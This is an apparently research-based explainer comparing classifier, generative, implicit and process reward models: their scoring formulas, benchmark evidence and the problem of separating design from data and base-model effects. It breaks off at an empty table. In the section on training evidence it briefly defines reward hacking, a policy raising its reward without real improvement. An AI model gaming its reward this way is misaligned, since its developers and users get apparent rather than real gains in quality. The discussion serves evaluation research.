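# Which reward model weaknesses persist across classifier, generative, implicit and process reward models

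## What are the four kinds of reward model, and how does each produce a score?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives a number, or a ranking, for how good the answer is. Language model developers use it in place of human judgement because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or well-argued answer, and people are too slow to grade everything a language model produces during training. Developers collect a limited number of judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade the remaining answers.

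Its best-known use is in training. The language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. When the judgements come from people, the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its aim as

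$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward and π the policy. The reference model π_ref is normally the policy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

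A reward model can also pick among finished answers without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to one prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used up to 1,860 solutions per maths problem. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, preferred a weighted vote, in which they added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the largest total. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) pairs the reward model with an exact but resource-intensive checker, so the relevant quantity is the probability that an answer with a given score will pass the check. Developers also filter training data by reward, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in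 *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*.

Classifier, generative and implicit reward models differ in how they produce a score, while a process reward model is defined by what it scores, which is each step of a solution. An outcome reward model scores only the whole answer. A process reward model can itself be a classifier, generative or implicit.

The same problem is used below as an example for all four kinds of reward model. It comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, and appears in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). Tim drops a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He takes Netflix for 10 dollars, plus two other services that cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying those two together. How much does he save? Answer A is 34 dollars, based on a price of 16 dollars for the pair. Answer B is 42 dollars, based on a price of 8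 dollars for the pair, which comes from a misreading that misses the word "each". The scores for A and B are invented for illustration.

### The classifier reward model

A language model has two parts. A large network turns the text so far into a hidden representation, which is a long list of numbers, and a matrix then turns that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a classifier reward model, developers replace the matrix with a single learned vector u. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the reward is the inner product of that vector with the hidden representation h of the prompt and answer:

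$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

That is, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The outcome can be any real number.

The usual training data are preference pairs: a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. To get from such pairs to scores, developers use a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

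$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives answer A 1.7 and answer B 0.9. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model puts the chance that a judge prefers A at 69%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice that the judge actually made:

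$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

If the judge chose A, the loss on this pair is 0.37, and the update pushes the two scores apart. If the judge chose B, the loss is 1.17, and the update more strongly pushes them towards each other.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.7 and 100.9 would also give 69%. Rafailov and colleagues show more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences, and the same best policy in the RLHF objective above, if they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. You therefore can't tell which answer is better by comparing a score of 1.7 on one prompt with 0.9 on another, unless the scores have been normalised first.

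When the training data consist of answers labelled "correct" or "incorrect" rather than pairs, developers pass the score through σ and train the model so that the result estimates the probability that the answer is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another variant, in which the model learns to predict a numerical rating.

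The design that puts a linear layer on top of a language model dates from the early RLHF work of Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, and for years most people used "reward model" to mean this design. It is still in use. Liu and colleagues' list of representative models, which extends into 2026, includes the open Skywork-Reward classifiers, the later of which learned from 26 million preference pairs.

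### The generative reward model

A generative reward model keeps the token-predicting matrix and gives its verdict in tokens. In the simplest version, developers append a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and read off the probability of "Yes":

$$r(x,y)=p(\text{Yes}\mid x,\,y,\,\text{question})$$

Zhang and colleagues train a generative reward model to predict the next token, which should be "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", so answer A might get 0.92 and answer B 0.35.

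This version is closer to the classifier than its name suggests. The matrix has one row of numbers for "Yes" and one for "No". The model compares the two words by taking the inner product of the hidden representation with the difference between those rows. This is the classifier's formula with a vector taken from the vocabulary matrix. Razin and colleagues therefore treat the "Yes" model as a variant of the explicit reward model, their term for the classifier.

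The designs separate once the model writes something before its verdict. In the second version from Zhang and colleagues, the model first produces a written check of the solution and only then the "Yes" or "No", so the probability depends on the check as well as on the answer. Since the text comes from random sampling, a second check can come out differently, and the score is an average over K of them:

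$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,\,y,\,\text{check}_i,\,\text{question})$$

Zhang and colleagues normally used K = 32. If three checks of answer B end in probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, the score is their average, 0.25. The third check presumably missed the word "each", and the other two outweigh it. Repeated runs don't help a classifier, because it gives the same text the same score every time. Averaging takes more time because the model has to write every check.

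Other generative models compare two answers in the same prompt and name the better one. *Reward Auditor* (2025) turns this choice into a number by taking the log probability of the token that names the first answer as the winner. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.8, the reward is ln 0.8, or about −0.22. A judge that only names winners produces a ranking, and ranking many answers takes many comparisons. The prompt can also ask for a plain rating in words or digits, or supply a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The model checks the criteria one by one, and the results add up to the reward.

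Some generative reward models are general-purpose language models that are prompted to grade without being trained for it. Researchers call them LLM judges, and Zheng and colleagues made the practice popular in 2023. Zhang and colleagues' trained verifiers followed in 2024. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used generative verifiers, which are also given a reference answer, to supply the reward for reinforcement learning in subjects beyond maths and code. Generative models are prominent in the newest research. Of the text-only models that Liu and colleagues list for scoring whole answers, the two dated 2026 are both generative. One of them, *AgentV-RL* (2026), first plans its verification without judging anything, then carries out the plan one step at a time, and finally reviews the work and returns true or false.

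### The implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way of training a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. It nevertheless leaves one behind. The argument of Rafailov and colleagues starts from the RLHF objective, whose best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives

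$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which is infeasible to compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. The remaining term, β times the log ratio, is the implicit reward. DPO uses it in the Bradley-Terry loss, where a classifier would use its inner product, and trains the policy directly.

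Suppose the trained policy gives answer A a log probability of −20, the reference model gives it −24, and β is 0.1. The implicit reward is 0.1 × (−20 − (−24)) = 0.4, and training has made A about 55 times as probable as it was. If answer B has a log probability of −18 under the policy and −17 under the reference model, its implicit reward is −0.1. B gets a lower reward than A even though it is more probable under the policy, because the reward measures only the change in probability from the reference model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.5 between the two rewards corresponds to a 62% probability that A is preferred.

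In principle, this form does not limit which preferences the model can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function matches some policy's log ratio, up to a prompt-dependent amount that does not affect preferences. Razin and colleagues point out that a classifier and an implicit reward model can share the same base model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward.

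After DPO training, the log ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities can be used to score answers without further training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses this implicit reward to train the same policy further. The log ratio is also still used to score the steps of a solution, and Liu and colleagues list it among the ways to avoid costly step labels.

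### The process reward model

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained an early one in 2022. It predicts the token "correct" or "incorrect" after every step, and its training labels come from people who marked the first major mistake in each solution. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels (positive, negative or neutral) for 75,000 solutions and released them as the PRM800K dataset. Their model scores every step in one pass over the solution.

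Each of the three ways to produce a number works for steps as well:

| How the number arises | Score for the whole answer | Score for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Linear layer applied at the end of the answer | The same layer applied at the end of every step |
| Generative | Verdict, or probability of a verdict token, for the answer | Verdict, or probability of a verdict token, for every step |
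| Implicit | Log ratio for all the tokens of the answer | Log ratio for the tokens of one step, given the steps before it |

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes a generative reward model that scores each step by the probability of a token meaning "no error". The line between generative and classifier models is blurry. That paper classifies Lightman and colleagues' model as generative because it predicts a token, while Liu and colleagues classify it as discriminative because it writes no text before the score. *AgentV-RL* can also be confusing to classify, because it examines a solution step by step but returns a single verdict on the whole answer.

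To compare two solutions, the user of a process reward model has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. For example, the steps of answer B might score 0.95 (Netflix costs 10 dollars), 0.10 (the pair costs 8 dollars) and 0.80 (60 minus 18 is 42, which follows from the earlier steps), while those of answer A might score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
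| Minimum | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Last step | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Sum | 2.60 | 1.85 |

*VersaPRM* (2025) describes three rules for combining step scores into one score: taking the minimum, the last step's score or the average. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they define as the probability that every step is correct, and noted that it is slightly biased against solutions with many steps. A sum of positive scores favors solutions with more steps. The choice of rule affects which answers are selected and, when the score is used for training, what the policy learns.

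In the table, only the last-step rule scores the wrong answer higher. Whether this is a fair use of the rule depends on what the step scores mean. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so their model's score at the last step reflects every step so far, and a well-trained model of that kind would have given answer B's last step a low score. The invented scores in the table rate each step separately, so the last score carries no information about the second step. Liu and colleagues describe a third meaning, in which the score estimates the chance of reaching the right final answer from that step onward. Developers get labels for this by completing the solution many times from that step and counting successes, which is cheaper than human annotation but noisier.

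The measured differences between the rules are modest. Lightman and colleagues picked from 1,860 solutions per problem and solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as negative, they solved 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the minimum. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares rules for several released models, which pick the best of eight solutions on three Chinese maths benchmarks. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B averages 78.3% with the last step and 80.4% with the product, while Skywork-PRM-7B averages 80.6% with the last step and 80.2% with the product. No rule is best for every model, probably in part because the models learned from different kinds of label.

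For the implicit kind, adding the step rewards is the natural rule. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its parts, so the step rewards add up exactly to the reward for the whole answer. Answer A's 0.4, for example, might split into 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10. A developer can therefore train on labels for whole answers and obtain step scores without any step labels, as Liu and colleagues report of a model called ImplicitPRM.

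*PRISM* (2026) uses process rewards to guide reasoning at inference time. Its verifier writes a score of +1, 0 or −1 for each step and a separate verdict on the final answer. A solution's overall score is below 0.3 if the verifier judges the final answer wrong and at least 0.5 if it judges the answer correct, so the step scores only determine the order within each group.

### Ranking accuracy

Scores from different designs have no common scale, so a classifier's 1.7, a probability of 0.92 and a log ratio of 0.4 cannot be compared directly. However, it is possible to compare how each design ranks the same two answers. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, so a model that gives every answer the same score gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

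In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark on this measure, and ran classifiers and DPO-trained models on the same pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) followed it with *RewardBench 2*, which offers one correct answer and three incorrect ones on most prompts, lowering the score for guessing to 25%. They tested generative models both by having them choose among the four answers and by having them rate each answer separately, and reported the better result for each model. In their mid-2025 table, a Skywork classifier with 8 billion parameters led with 84.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5. Process reward models mostly have separate benchmarks, and many papers on these models instead report the share of problems solved by best-of-N selection.

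Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. Answer A beats answer B whether the scores are 1.7 and 0.9 or 17 and 0.9, but training on the second pair would push a policy much more strongly towards A. Malik and colleagues test for this in one part of their benchmark, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model scores well on these questions only if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

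## What evidence would show that a weakness does not come from the design?

Ranking accuracy lets researchers compare different designs on the same pairs, but it doesn't explain why their results agree or differ. Suppose a classifier and a generative reward model both lose accuracy on paraphrased answers. The cause may be something other than the design, such as shared training data, a shared base model or a flaw in the benchmark. If only the classifier loses accuracy, its design is one possible reason among several.

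On a group of older preference test sets in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 leaderboard, the classifier Starling-RM-34B scored 71.4 and the DPO-trained Tulu-2-DPO-70B scored 52.8. Three smaller DPO-trained models scored between 49.5 and 55.7, so the low score was not unique to Tulu. The gap may come from the implicit reward, but the leaderboard alone isn't enough to tell, because Starling and Tulu also started from different language models (Yi 34B and Llama 2) and were trained on different preference data.

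### What released models may have in common

A reward model's base model affects how it scores answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models based on either Llama or Gemma. They compared how the models ranked one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". In one case, the same developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model on the same preference data, but the Llama-based model still gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to variants of "Love".

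Christian and colleagues then used the log ratio between the probabilities of a Llama and a Gemma chat model as an implicit reward. "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" second lowest. This ratio compares two base models, while DPO's implicit reward compares a trained policy with its own starting point. The result therefore traces the preference to the base models, but it doesn't establish that DPO-trained reward models share it.

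Preference data can matter just as much. Malik and colleagues trained classifiers on several combinations of base model and preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2. Its Factuality part tests whether a reward model prefers accurate answers to ones with factual errors, and its Focus part tests whether it prefers on-topic answers to off-topic ones.

| Base model | Preference data | Factuality | Focus | Maths |
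|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9 | 93.7 | 60.7 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 76.2 | 63.9 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5 | 92.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 76.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6 | 83.4 | 71.6 |

All of these models are classifiers, so none of the differences come from the kind of reward model. Switching from Tulu to Skywork data lowers Factuality by 8.5 to 12.9 points and raises Focus by 7.4 to 22.4 points. Malik and colleagues consider the base model decisive for maths. The table supports this for the Skywork data, where the three base models differ by up to 10.9 points, but with the Tulu data they differ by only 2.2 points. The maths part has 183 prompts, so a score near 62% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and a 2.2-point difference could easily be chance.

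A benchmark can also hide a weakness or make one appear where there is none. Each of the 447 maths pairs in Lambert and colleagues' benchmark contains a reference solution written by a person and a faulty one written by a language model. A reward model of any kind could rank many of these pairs correctly by recognising human writing, without checking the maths. If it gave lower scores to human writing, it would rank them wrongly for reasons unrelated to maths.

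Malik and colleagues collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model or a related model. A benchmark that takes most of its chosen answers from Llama models would therefore give Llama-based reward models an advantage, whatever their design.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a weakness does not depend on the design falls into three grades, according to how many of these other explanations it rules out.

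| Grade | What researchers find | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Released-model evidence | The weakness appears in released models of several kinds | Shared data, a shared base model or a benchmark flaw |
| Matched evidence | The weakness remains when reward models share base model and training data and differ only in design | Which of the shared ingredients causes it, and whether it matters in use |
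| Training evidence | A policy trained against each kind exploits the weakness | Whether a different policy or training method would exploit it too |

A matched comparison is more informative about the design when the results differ than when they agree. If the classifier fails and the generative model doesn't, the design caused the difference, at least for that base model and data. If both fail, changing the design was not enough to remove the weakness, but the cause could still be the base model, the data or the test. Finding the cause requires varying those too.

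One model of each kind is also too few, because a weakness may come from the random seed rather than the design. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave very differently on other data, even if only the random seed differed between training runs. They contrast this with structural failures, where the training data favour the wrong behaviour. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so one would expect every accurate model trained on them to use the marks.

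In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models are underspecified, meaning that models with similar accuracy can still favor different answers. They pretrained a language model with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version with five more, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were about equally accurate on held-out data. On one summarization task, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining seeds chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining seed scored each other's choices too highly.

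A difference between one classifier and one generative model may be due to the seed, and agreement between them may come from their shared base model, so the comparison should be repeated with several seeds and base models. Razin and colleagues compared classifiers with implicit reward models using six base models and three seeds, and counted accuracies within one percentage point of each other as a tie.

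Training evidence is graded separately because ranking tests don't reliably predict what happens in training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a classifier and a generative reward model from the same base model on the same preference dataset. The generative model was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of its advantage disappeared when the two models supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as preliminary, and it is not perfectly matched. The dataset includes written rationales from human annotators, which a generative model can learn from but the classifier's Bradley-Terry loss does not use.

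Malik and colleagues found a larger mismatch among classifiers alone. They used 17 classifiers to train the same policy, Tulu 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks before this training. A classifier built on that same Tulu model scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 and raised the policy's average to 60.2. One built on Llama 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on the benchmark but raised the average only to 54.5. In best-of-16 selection, the Llama-based classifier did better, with 56.4 against 48.0 for the Tulu-based one. They conclude that the reward model should come from the same model family as the policy. An experiment that trains a policy against a classifier from its own family and a generative model from another could not separate the effect of family from the effect of design.

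Training experiments also need an independent measure of quality, because they test for reward hacking, which is a gain in reward without a matching gain in what the reward was meant to measure. If the reward and the evaluation have the same weakness, a policy that exploits it will appear to have improved. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained policies with a larger reward model, but it had been trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and might have had the same weaknesses. They therefore added a prompted LLM judge that had not been trained on those data.

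### An example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers train a classifier and a generative reward model from the same base model, each once on data set 1 and once on data set 2. They then measure how far each model's ranking accuracy drops when the answers are paraphrased, so a fall from 80% to 65% is a drop of 15 points. The table gives four hypothetical outcomes.

| What the weakness follows | Classifier, data set 1 | Classifier, data set 2 | Generative, data set 1 | Generative, data set 2 |
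|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | 15 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| The design | 15 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Neither | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| One combination of the two | 15 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In the first row, both designs have large drops on data set 1 and small drops on data set 2. The average drop is 9.5 points for each design, but 14.5 points for data set 1 and 4.5 for data set 2, so changing the design would achieve almost nothing. In the second row, the average drop is 14.5 points for one design and 4.5 for the other, while the data sets average 10 and 9. Changing the design would help in this case.

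In the third row, the weakness persists after both changes. The base model or the paraphrases could be responsible, or the two data sets could share a flaw. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with another base model and with data chosen to lack the suspected flaw. In the fourth row, the large drop appears only when a classifier learns from data set 1, so neither the design nor the data is sufficient on its own.

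Suppose the only released models are a classifier trained on data set 1 and a generative model trained on data set 2. Their drops would be 15 and 5 in the first row and 15 and 4 in the second, so an observer could hardly tell a weakness of the data from a weakness of the design. If both models had instead been trained on data set 1, the drops would be 15 and 14 in both the first and third rows. The observer would see a weakness shared by two designs in each row, although better data would nearly remove the one in the first.

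### Why the designs are hard to compare

The designs' scores have no common scale, so raw scores can't show how much each design penalizes the same flaw. Razin and colleagues therefore divide the gap between two rewards by the standard deviation of that model's rewards. Malik and colleagues convert scores to ranks when they compare which language models' answers each reward model prefers. Ranks remove the differences in scale but also discard the size of the gaps between scores, which matters in training.

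Ties can distort results when judges give ratings. Malik and colleagues asked LLM judges to rate each answer from 1 to 10 and found that they often gave several answers the same rating. A judge gets half a point if the correct answer shares the top rating with one other, and a quarter if all four answers tie, which is the same as for guessing. Coarse ratings can also hide a weakness. Suppose paraphrasing makes an answer look slightly worse to both a classifier and a judge. The classifier's score might fall from 1.7 to 1.4, below another answer's 1.5, while the judge's rating stays at 8. The classifier would then seem less robust, although the wording affected both models.

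Another difficulty is that some models see one answer at a time and others see two. A pairwise judge, which compares two answers, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible with fixed scores. To use such a judge in reinforcement learning, researchers have to convert its verdicts into a score for each answer, and the conversion method affects the result. Wang and colleagues first used the probability that an answer beats a reference answer. They report that these probabilities often collapse when the model reasons before its verdict, which makes them poor measures of quality. When they built the reward from rankings instead, the trained policy's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 41.3%. At least part of the generative model's apparent weakness therefore came from the conversion.

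Researchers also test different kinds of reward model on different subjects. Tests of process reward models mostly use maths problems, whereas much of the evidence on classifiers and LLM judges comes from chat. The same test can also involve a different kind of shift for different models. Razin and colleagues treat the maths part of RewardBench as a domain shift for reward models trained on general chat, because the subject differs from their training data. For models trained on maths data, they treat it as a wording shift, because only the form of the answers has changed. The kind of shift can change which design looks better. In *GRAM* (2025), a classifier did better than a generative model on test data like the training data, but worse on unfamiliar data.

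The same symptom can have different causes. A classifier may prefer long answers because the longer answer usually won in its training pairs. A process reward model may prefer them because its user adds up positive step scores. Balancing the lengths in the training pairs would reduce the preference in the classifier, and averaging the step scores would reduce it in the process reward model. If each remedy works only on its own model, the two models have separate weaknesses.

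### Avoidable weaknesses and untested designs

A persistent weakness is one that researchers have found in more than one kind of reward model and that changing the design alone does not remove. It may still be avoidable. All four kinds usually start from pretrained language models, and their developers often use similar collections of preferences or step labels. Changing the starting model or the data can have large effects. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, changing the data but not the design raised the Tulu-based classifier's score on Focus by 22.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues make a related point about underspecified training. If many models fit the training data equally well, some may lack the weakness, and selecting those need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

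A lack of reports does not show that a design is free of a weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues did not compare designs, and Razin and colleagues scored whole answers rather than steps, so neither study can show that process reward models lack a weakness. Researchers also tend to look for a weakness where they expect it. They can test a pairwise judge for favouring whichever answer comes first, but not a classifier that scores one answer at a time. Finding a weakness in both of the two kinds tested means something different from finding it in two of four, and the correct entry for an untested kind is "unknown".

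## What changes when only the form of the reward changes?

To compare classifier and implicit reward models, Razin and colleagues built both kinds from each of six instruction-tuned language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained all parameters and used the same data and loss for both kinds, so only the reward formula differed.

The experiment had two versions. In the first, the reward models trained on 2,000 pairs of general chat answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. In the second, they trained on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from RewardMATH. Both versions tested the models on new pairs from the same dataset, a wording shift and a domain shift. For the chat models' wording shift, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Razin and colleagues read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept their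 meaning. The chat models' domain shift was maths and code. For the maths models, the wording shift was the maths part of RewardBench, and the domain shift was code and all versions of the chat test.

| Training data | Test | Classifier | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Wording shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
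| Maths | Wording shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

These ranking accuracies are averages over the six base models and three random seeds. Each test set has only about 200 pairs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The form of the reward has its clearest effect when the wording of the maths solutions changes. The classifier and the implicit reward model both rank new RewardMATH pairs almost perfectly, but when the solutions come from RewardBench, the classifier's accuracy stays near 99% while the implicit model's falls to about chance. The classifier's score may overstate its ability to judge maths, because a reward model can rank many of RewardBench's maths pairs correctly just by recognising human writing.

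In chat, the classifier is more accurate than the implicit reward under the wording shift, but it loses more accuracy, 8.7 points against 4.4. The implicit reward loses less because it starts much lower. Razin and colleagues attribute that low start to the same sensitivity to wording. New chat answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words, so even the ordinary test contains a mild wording shift. The chat results alone do not establish this explanation, but the maths results support it. Replacing the implicit reward with a classifier raised accuracy on reworded answers but did not remove the sensitivity to wording.

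The results differ under domain shift. After training on maths, both designs score close to 50% on chat and code. The training data are a likely cause, since 1,000 pairs of maths solutions contain little information about what makes a chat answer good. After training on chat, both designs do better than chance on maths and code, and the implicit reward is 9.9 points ahead. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this gap open.

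The implicit reward even scores higher on maths and code than on the chat data it learned from. A change of subject should not make ranking easier, so the maths and code pairs are probably inherently easier or contain some cue that helps this reward rank them. Accuracies on different test sets are therefore a poor measure of how much a shift harms ranking. Comparing the two designs on the same test is more reliable.

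Razin and colleagues also measured the gap between the rewards for the two responses in each pair, in standard deviations. The classifier had the larger gap in all six rows of the table. For the maths models under the wording shift, for example, the gap was 1.67 for the classifier and 1.04 for the implicit reward. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that larger gaps help reinforcement learning, because a reward that hardly varies gives the policy little to learn from. But a large gap can favour the worse response. On new subjects after chat training, the classifier had larger gaps (0.81 against 0.73) but less accurate rankings.

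### How an update changes the reward of an unseen answer

To explain the results, Razin and colleagues asked how one training step on one preference pair changes the reward of a different answer. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only the classifier's vector u or, for the implicit reward, the matrix U that turns representations into token probabilities.

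For the classifier, a training step moves u towards the representation of the chosen answer and away from that of the rejected one. The reward of a new answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ then changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^{+}}-h_{x,y^{-}}\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong order before the step. The new answer's reward rises if its representation has a larger inner product with the chosen answer's representation than with the rejected answer's. The new answer's words affect this change only through its representation.

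Suppose the chosen answer is "yes", represented as (1, 0), and the rejected answer is "no", represented as (0, 1). These numbers are invented, and real representations have thousands of entries. If "certainly" is represented as (0.9, 0.2), its reward rises by 0.7ηg. If "nope" is represented as (0.1, 0.8), its reward falls by the same amount. The classifier now ranks "certainly" above "nope" without having seen either word in training.

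The implicit reward behaves differently. When an answer is a single token, its log probability is

$$\ln\pi(y\mid x)=\langle U_y,h_x\rangle-\ln\sum_{v}e^{\langle U_v,h_x\rangle}$$

where U_y is the row of the matrix that belongs to token y. The representation h_x is that of the prompt alone, because the model predicts the token before reading it. It is therefore the same for every possible answer, and only the rows can tell two answers apart. The sum over the vocabulary is also the same for both answers and cancels from the difference between their rewards:

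$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\,\big\langle (U_{y_1}-U^{0}_{y_1})-(U_{y_2}-U^{0}_{y_2}),\;h_x\big\rangle$$

U⁰ is the matrix before training. A step on the pair "yes" and "no" changes only the rows for those two tokens. The rows for "certainly" and "nope" stay the same, so both brackets are zero and the two answers remain tied. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward fits its training pairs perfectly but has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of unseen tokens, regardless of the length of training or the representations.

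The corresponding guarantee for the classifier depends on the base model's representations. The classifier's vector converges in direction to the one that separates the chosen from the rejected training answers by the widest margin. The classifier then correctly ranks at least the new pairs that this widest-margin vector ranks correctly. If the representations do not place similar meanings close together, the theorem guarantees little about the classifier's accuracy on new pairs.

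Longer answers make the implicit reward's behaviour more complicated, and potentially worse. The change in reward becomes a sum over all pairs of one token from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi(a\mid c_b)-\pi(b\mid c_a)+\langle\pi(\cdot\mid c_a),\pi(\cdot\mid c_b)\rangle$$

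Here a is the new token, b is the training token, and c_a and c_b are the texts that precede them. The update adds the contributions of the chosen answer and subtracts those of the rejected one. The coefficient is positive if the two tokens are identical, but it can be negative if they differ, especially when each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

For instance, let the model give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and "no" 0.1 in both contexts. The coefficient between "certainly" and the chosen token "yes" is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Between "certainly" and the rejected token "no" it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.42 = −0.08. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.48 + 0.08 = −0.40, so the reward of "certainly" falls although it means the same as the chosen answer. Training has given more probability to "yes", which leaves less for "certainly".

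When answers to the same prompt are one token long, unseen answers all fall by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. In longer answers the contexts differ, so a paraphrase of a good answer can fall more than a paraphrase of a bad one.

### Agreement in other words

Razin and colleagues tested this on a small task, training all of the reward models' parameters and using answers several words long. The prompts asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The four chosen answers were short sentences expressing agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement. After training on 80 prompts, the reward models ranked the original sentences and then paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

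| Answers | Prompts | Classifier | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
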